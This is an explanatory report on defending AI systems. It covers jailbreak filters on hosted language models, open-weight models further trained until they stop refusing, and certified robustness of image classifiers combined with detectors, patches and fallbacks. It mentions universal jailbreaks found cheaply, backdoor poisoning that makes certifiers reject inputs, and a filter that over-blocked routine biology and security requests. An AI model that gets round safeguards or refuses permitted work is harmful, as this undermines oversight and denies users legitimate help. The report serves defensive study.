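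Claude Fable 5 shows how much can depend on a filter. A jailbreak of the model prompted US export controls, and the model returned at the start of July 2026 with a new filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the filter blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Because this figure covers a known attack, it is equivalent to accuracy on the repair set. The FAR.AI test two weeks later gives some independent evidence about other attacks, but only fixed ones.

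Anthropic also set the filter to block more borderline requests than on earlier models. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin. As with image detectors, catching more attacks this way means more false positives. Some of the blocked work, such as testing a company's defences by breaking into its systems, is routine for security professionals. Anthropic plans to block it until it can better restrict access to people it can trust, because an attacker's request may have the same text as a professional's.

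The margin can also be too wide. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. A cut of that size suggests that the company was willing to answer most of the requests that had been blocked.

Even a good filter can stop only attacks that pass through it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons filters had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters' refusal rates and hours of testing do not apply to those exchanges. When Anthropic introduced the filters in 2025, it planned several layers of protection, including later review of conversations,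 access controls and rapid response, so that one failure would not remove all protection.

### Models that anyone can download

Filters and updates work because the company runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone can run the model and leave out any filter supplied with it. Users can also directly alter how the model produces its answers, or train it further until it no longer refuses.

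Patching downloadable models is even harder. A company that hosts its model can replace a filter for every user at once, but when the developer of a downloadable model publishes a corrected version, the old one stays on other people's computers, and an attacker has no reason to switch. The developer also sees none of the attacks that people run privately, so it may have no examples for building a repair set. And the attacker can search for as long as necessary without leaving failed attempts in anyone's logs.

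Monitoring and access control, two of the five measures in GovAI's survey, largely depend on the model being hosted. Removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests happen before publication, so their effects remain in the published weights, though further training may weaken them. Testing before release matters more for models with published weights, because publication is hard to reverse.

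Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as IISD summarises it, likewise finds misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace. Hosting does not always protect a model, however. FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak for either of two hosted models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for less than $300.

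## Which guarantees survive when the three defences are combined

An operator who adds a detector or a patch to a certified classifier risks losing the proof, because the addition creates a new system and the certificate covers only the one that the verifier examined. Operators of hosted language models also reject suspicious requests and keep patching their filters, but they have no proof to lose.

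### Adding a detector to a certified classifier

Suppose a verifier has proved that a classifier gives a clean picture x its correct label y after any alteration within a budget ε. The operator places a detector in front of the classifier, which either rejects a picture or passes it on unchanged. For any alteration of x within the budget, the combined system either rejects the picture or returns y, so it never returns a wrong label. This holds even if an attacker controls which pictures the detector rejects.

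The combined system no longer guarantees that it always returns the right label, because the detector may reject some alteration within the budget, and an attacker needs to find only one. To keep the guarantee, the operator needs a certificate for the detector too. A detector is a classifier with two answers, "accept" and "reject", so a verifier can try to prove that it accepts everything within some distance of x. If the classifier's certificate has a radius of 0.5 and the detector's has a radius of 0.2, the system provably returns the right label up to 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it returns the right label or rejects the input. For stickers, CrossCert by Zhou and colleagues already gives a proof that the system returns the right label without a warning.

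The detector must not change the picture. If it blurs or cleans the picture first, the classifier receives a different input, which may lie outside the certified region. Verification then has to cover that step and the classifier together.

A detector can also look for attacks that the certificate does not cover, such as stickers or rotations when the certificate covers only small ℓ∞ changes. This protection is usually measured rather than proved, but it addresses Cullen and colleagues' concern that an operator with a certificate may see no need for other security measures.

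A classifier certified against faint changes and a masking detector certified against stickers may not stop an attacker who adds a sticker and also faintly changes the rest of the picture, because neither threat model covers both changes together. The masking proof requires the copy whose mask hides the sticker to be identical to its clean counterpart, and the faint changes make them differ. The operator can restore the guarantee by using the verifier to certify the right label for every masked copy of the clean picture at radius ε. If the faint changes are at most ε, the copy that hides the sticker then keeps the right label. If the attack changes the label of the whole picture, the two labels disagree and the detector gives a warning.

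### Changing the classifier

A certificate is calculated for a particular set of weights, so it no longer applies if the weights change. The network may be just as robust as before, but showing this requires a new proof.

Sometimes the old proof has enough slack to cover the repaired network. The two-layer toy network computes h₁ − 2h₂, and its certificate at ε = 0.1 showed that the score never falls below 0.4. Within that square of inputs, h₂ is at most 0.3. If a repair changes the weight −2 to −2.1, the score drops by at most 0.03 and stays positive, so the verifier does not need to run again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proves a general rule of this kind for repairs to the last layer. The change a proof can tolerate grows with its slack and shrinks with the size of the activations that enter the layer. The rule does not extend to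 earlier layers, where a change also alters the activations that later layers receive.

A module that switches on only for certain inputs is easier to combine with certificates. The system computes exactly what it did before wherever the module is off, so a certificate remains valid if no input in its region can switch the module on. PatchPro, for example, has modules that switch on within an ℓ∞ distance r of a stored picture. By the triangle inequality, such a module cannot affect a certificate of radius ε around another picture if the two pictures differ by more than r + ε in at least one colour value. If r and ε are both 8/255, a difference of 17/255 in a single colour value is enough. Two unrelated photographs will almost always differ by that much.

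This works only if the operator knows which inputs can activate the module. PatchPro also applies its modules to inputs outside the stored regions, choosing them by label, which could invalidate any certificate. Ben Hmida and colleagues' corrections for CIFAR-10 activate when a detector flags the input. A certificate for the original network would still hold only if the detector provably flagged no input in the certified region.

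### An example with 1,000 pictures

Suppose an operator tests a system on 1,000 clean pictures, and the verifier certifies the right label for 400 of them at radius ε. In use, the system runs the verifier on every picture and returns the label if it is certified at radius ε. Otherwise, a detector examines the picture, and the system either returns the label or rejects the picture.

Without an attack, 400 pictures get a certified answer. The detector rejects 30 (5%) of the other 600, and the remaining 570 get an uncertified answer. The table shows what happens to each group when an attacker stays within the budget.

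| Clean pictures | Proved | Measured | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 certified | Never a wrong label | How often altered versions get an answer | Provoke a rejection |
| 570 uncertified but accepted | No protection for the picture as a whole | Clean accuracy and the detector's hit rate | Get a wrong label past the detector, or provoke a rejection |
| 30 uncertified and rejected | No protection for the picture as a whole | False-positive rate and the detector's hit rate | Alter the picture until the detector accepts it with a wrong label |

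The 30 rejected pictures are as exposed as the 570. A detector that rejects a clean picture may accept an altered version of it.

For all 1,000 pictures, the full-radius rule provably ensures that an attacker within the budget can change a label only if the answer comes back uncertified. If the system marks certified answers, its users know that no such attack has changed them.

How many wrong labels get through depends on the detector. Suppose an attacker can fool the classifier on all 600 uncertified pictures, and the detector catches 42.8% of the attacks, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second network did against adaptive ℓ∞ attacks. About 343 wrong labels then reach the user. A better attack could raise that number, and the only proved limit is 600. The operator could prevent attacks from changing any accepted label by rejecting every picture without a certificate, but would then reject 600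 clean pictures instead of 30.

The order of the components matters too. If the detector examined every picture and rejected 5% of the certified ones as well, the system would leave another 20 clean pictures unanswered, and the share of pictures that it provably protects and also answers when clean would fall from 40% to 38%. In return, the detector would examine attacks outside the threat model. In the original order, a sticker that produces a wrong label with a certificate bypasses the detector. An operator who expects such attacks should accept the loss of the 20 pictures.

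### Attacks that provoke rejection

For the 400 certified pictures, an attacker within the budget can only stop the system from answering. If a person spends one minute reviewing each rejected picture, 30 rejections take half an hour, but the review takes nearly 17 hours if an attacker can make the system reject all 1,000 pictures.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz measured how many rejections a backdoor can cause (*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, 2021, a version of *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*). Poisoning 1% of the training data lowered certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. If the rejected inputs overload the fallback, it has to leave some of them unanswered or use a worse method for them.

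Testing on clean pictures doesn't reveal such a backdoor, because clean pictures lack the pattern that triggers it. Lorenz and colleagues also adapted existing backdoor defences and found that they had little or no effect. The 30 rejections in a clean test are therefore a poor guide to how much capacity a fallback needs. The fallback may have to handle the full load unless the operator can cut off the sender.

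### Proving again after a small change

If the operator repairs the weights of the example system, each of the 400 certificates lapses unless its slack covers the change. Renewing them all could take more than four days with a verifier that takes up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Incremental verification saves time by using the old proof to guide the new one.

Suppose a repair changes h₁ in the toy network from ReLU(2a − b) to ReLU(1.9a − b). A verifier that starts from scratch tries intervals first and gets a lower bound of −0.25 on the score, which proves nothing. It then splits the problem into two cases. The score is at least 0.33 where a is at least b, and at least 0.35 elsewhere, so the proof succeeds after three calculations. An incremental verifier reuses the split from the old proof and skips the failed attempt. Because it still calculates both bounds for the new network, a misleading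 old proof can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

A proof with n splits contains n failed calculations and n + 1 successful ones, so skipping the failures saves less than half the work. IVAN, the tool that Ugare and colleagues built, also drops splits that helped little in the old proof and favours those that helped most. For one MNIST problem this reduced the number of calculations from 345 to 14 and the time from 75.54 to 1.73 seconds.

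That was the best case. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft collision networks. The researchers had changed these networks by rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits. When they instead changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. With changes of 10%, it was slower than verifying from scratch on four of five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

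None of these tests used a repaired network, and a repair may change a few weights a lot. IVAN also requires the architecture to stay the same, so it suits a repair like that of Tao and colleagues better than Sotoudeh and Thakur's paired network or an added module.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* presents Olive, which uses the old proof to decide where a counterexample is most likely and searches there first. It was tested on 1,445 problems with 15 altered networks. On average, one version of Olive was between 1.7 and 36 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound, depending on the network, while IVAN was 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. The advantage over IVAN came from problems with a counterexample. Where the property held, Olive had to check every case and was about as fast as IVAN. Olive can therefore quickly show that a repair has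 broken a property, but it is no faster than IVAN at re-certifying a network that still satisfies the property.

Randomized smoothing allows a different shortcut. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, run the old and new networks on the same noisy copies of a picture and count how often they disagree. If they disagree on at most a share ζ of all noisy copies, the winning class loses at most that much probability, and the certified radius becomes

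R = σΦ⁻¹(p_lower − ζ).

In the earlier example with 9,900 of 10,000 votes for the winner, a disagreement of at most 1% lowers the radius from 0.55 to 0.50. After rounding to 8 bits, the average upper bound on disagreement was 0.9% for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.6% for an ImageNet network.

The method saves time because the rate of disagreement between similar networks is close to zero, and a proportion near zero takes fewer samples to estimate. Estimating a proportion to within half a percentage point takes about 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. The method was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying the new network from scratch. However, the new certificate relies on two estimates, and their chances of error add up.

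An operator can also prove a guarantee before the update. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) use interval bound propagation, with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs, to search for a large box of weights in which every network keeps at least a chosen average accuracy on an earlier task. The developer can then train on new data by any method, as long as the final weights stay in the box or the developer moves them back into it.

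This gives a proved limit on drawdown, which the repair methods described earlier only measured. The limit doesn't cover individual pictures or altered ones, so it doesn't preserve robustness certificates. It comes from a sample, so it also needs an allowance for chance. With 1,000 test pictures and 99% confidence, the standard formula that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use adds 4.8 percentage points to the possible error. In a deep network, loose interval bounds can also make the box so narrow for the early layers that those layers can hardly change.

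*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers the case where the network stays the same but the verification query changes, such as when an operator tries several radii around one image. The method reuses conflicts, which are combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out.

### The working cycle

These rules suggest a cycle for running a system with all three defences. The operator certifies what the verifier can prove, monitors inputs during use, sends rejected ones to a fallback, patches the failures that turn up, and certifies the patched system before it replaces the old one. Recertifying may take days, and the old system stays in use with its known failure until the patched one has certificates. Meanwhile, the operator can reject inputs near that failure, because extra rejections never break the guarantee "never a wrong label".

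Control engineers have long used part of this cycle under the name Simplex. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, a learned controller runs the machine while a monitor checks that conditions remain safe. If they don't, a simpler controller takes over. Its only task is to keep the machine safe, so it may be slow or clumsy, but engineers can verify it even when the learned controller is far too large to verify.

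The handover to the fallback has to come early enough for the fallback to work. An image classifier can reject a picture at any time, but a fallback may be unable to save an aircraft that is already leaving the runway. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) therefore calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach next. It checks the certificate there and can trigger the fallback before the system leaves the certified region. The paper tests the monitor on a simulated task in which one satellite approaches another.

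*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. When a detector reports a failure, the fallback slows the aircraft, and stops it if the failures continue. In two examples where the network alone steered off the runway, the combined system stayed on it. It ran 25 times a second, compared with 33 for the network alone. But the detector relies on the same camera images as the network, so an attacker who alters them might fool both. Another version of the fallback steers by satellite positioning, which an altered camera image cannot affect, but it still takes over only when the detector reports a failure.

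Monitoring can also supply the examples for a patch. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), the monitor warns when the controller breaks a safety rule or when a condition of its certificate fails. The second kind of warning can reveal states that are still safe but lead inevitably to an accident. The method adds these states to the training data and retrains both the controller and the certificate. Retraining does not guarantee that either is correct, so a verifier would still have to check both.

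*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) combines a network with a patch that covers all its errors. The networks imitate large tables of advice for pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. The researchers run each network on every point of a grid of possible situations and store the table's advice wherever the network's differs. In use, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and applies the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's advice.

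The networks alone matched the table at 99.65% of the grid points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. With the corrections, the system matches it at every point. Each correction applies to a single grid point, so it cannot change the answer at any other. The guarantee doesn't show that the rounded situation calls for the same advice as the real one, or that the sensor readings are accurate.

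An earlier version avoided the rounding by dividing the situations into 304,000 boxes and running a verifier on each. Where the verifier could not prove that the network agreed with the table throughout a box, the system used the table instead, so the only effect of a failed proof was higher memory use.

Safety Nets are meant to save memory, but this demonstration doesn't yet do so convincingly. The two systems take up 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, and Christensen and colleagues compare them with a table of at least 4 GiB for a fuller collision system. But storing one byte of advice for each point of the two systems' own grids would take only about 2 and 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the larger system to 20 MiB. They also stress that both are reduced versions of the real collision systems and that a version for actual use would be considerably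 larger.

Hosted language models routinely go through monitoring, rejection and patching, but they have no certificate at the start or end of the cycle.

### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These systems include those that sort job applicants or serve as safety components in machines. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

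That list covers most of the working cycle but does not require a proof. A provider could offer certificates as evidence or rely on a tested detector, a fallback and regular patches. The word "appropriate" leaves open whether those tests must include adaptive attacks.

The requirement does not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, which had been due to comply from 2 August 2026. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

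The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Under this scheme, an attack that provokes rejections targets availability, while one that causes a wrong label violates integrity. The taxonomy discusses adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as defences against adversarial inputs, and describes how they reduce accuracy or add computing time. It is voluntary guidance and does not require anyone to use a certificate.

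Aviation regulators come closer to asking for one. According to Christensen and colleagues, the objectives in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning include a numerical bound on errors for new inputs, verification against formal requirements, and evidence that the network behaves stably under all the conditions it is meant for. EASA acknowledges that statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets meet these objectives because the developers check every point on the grid. Nobody can check every possible camera image, since even a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible settings each.
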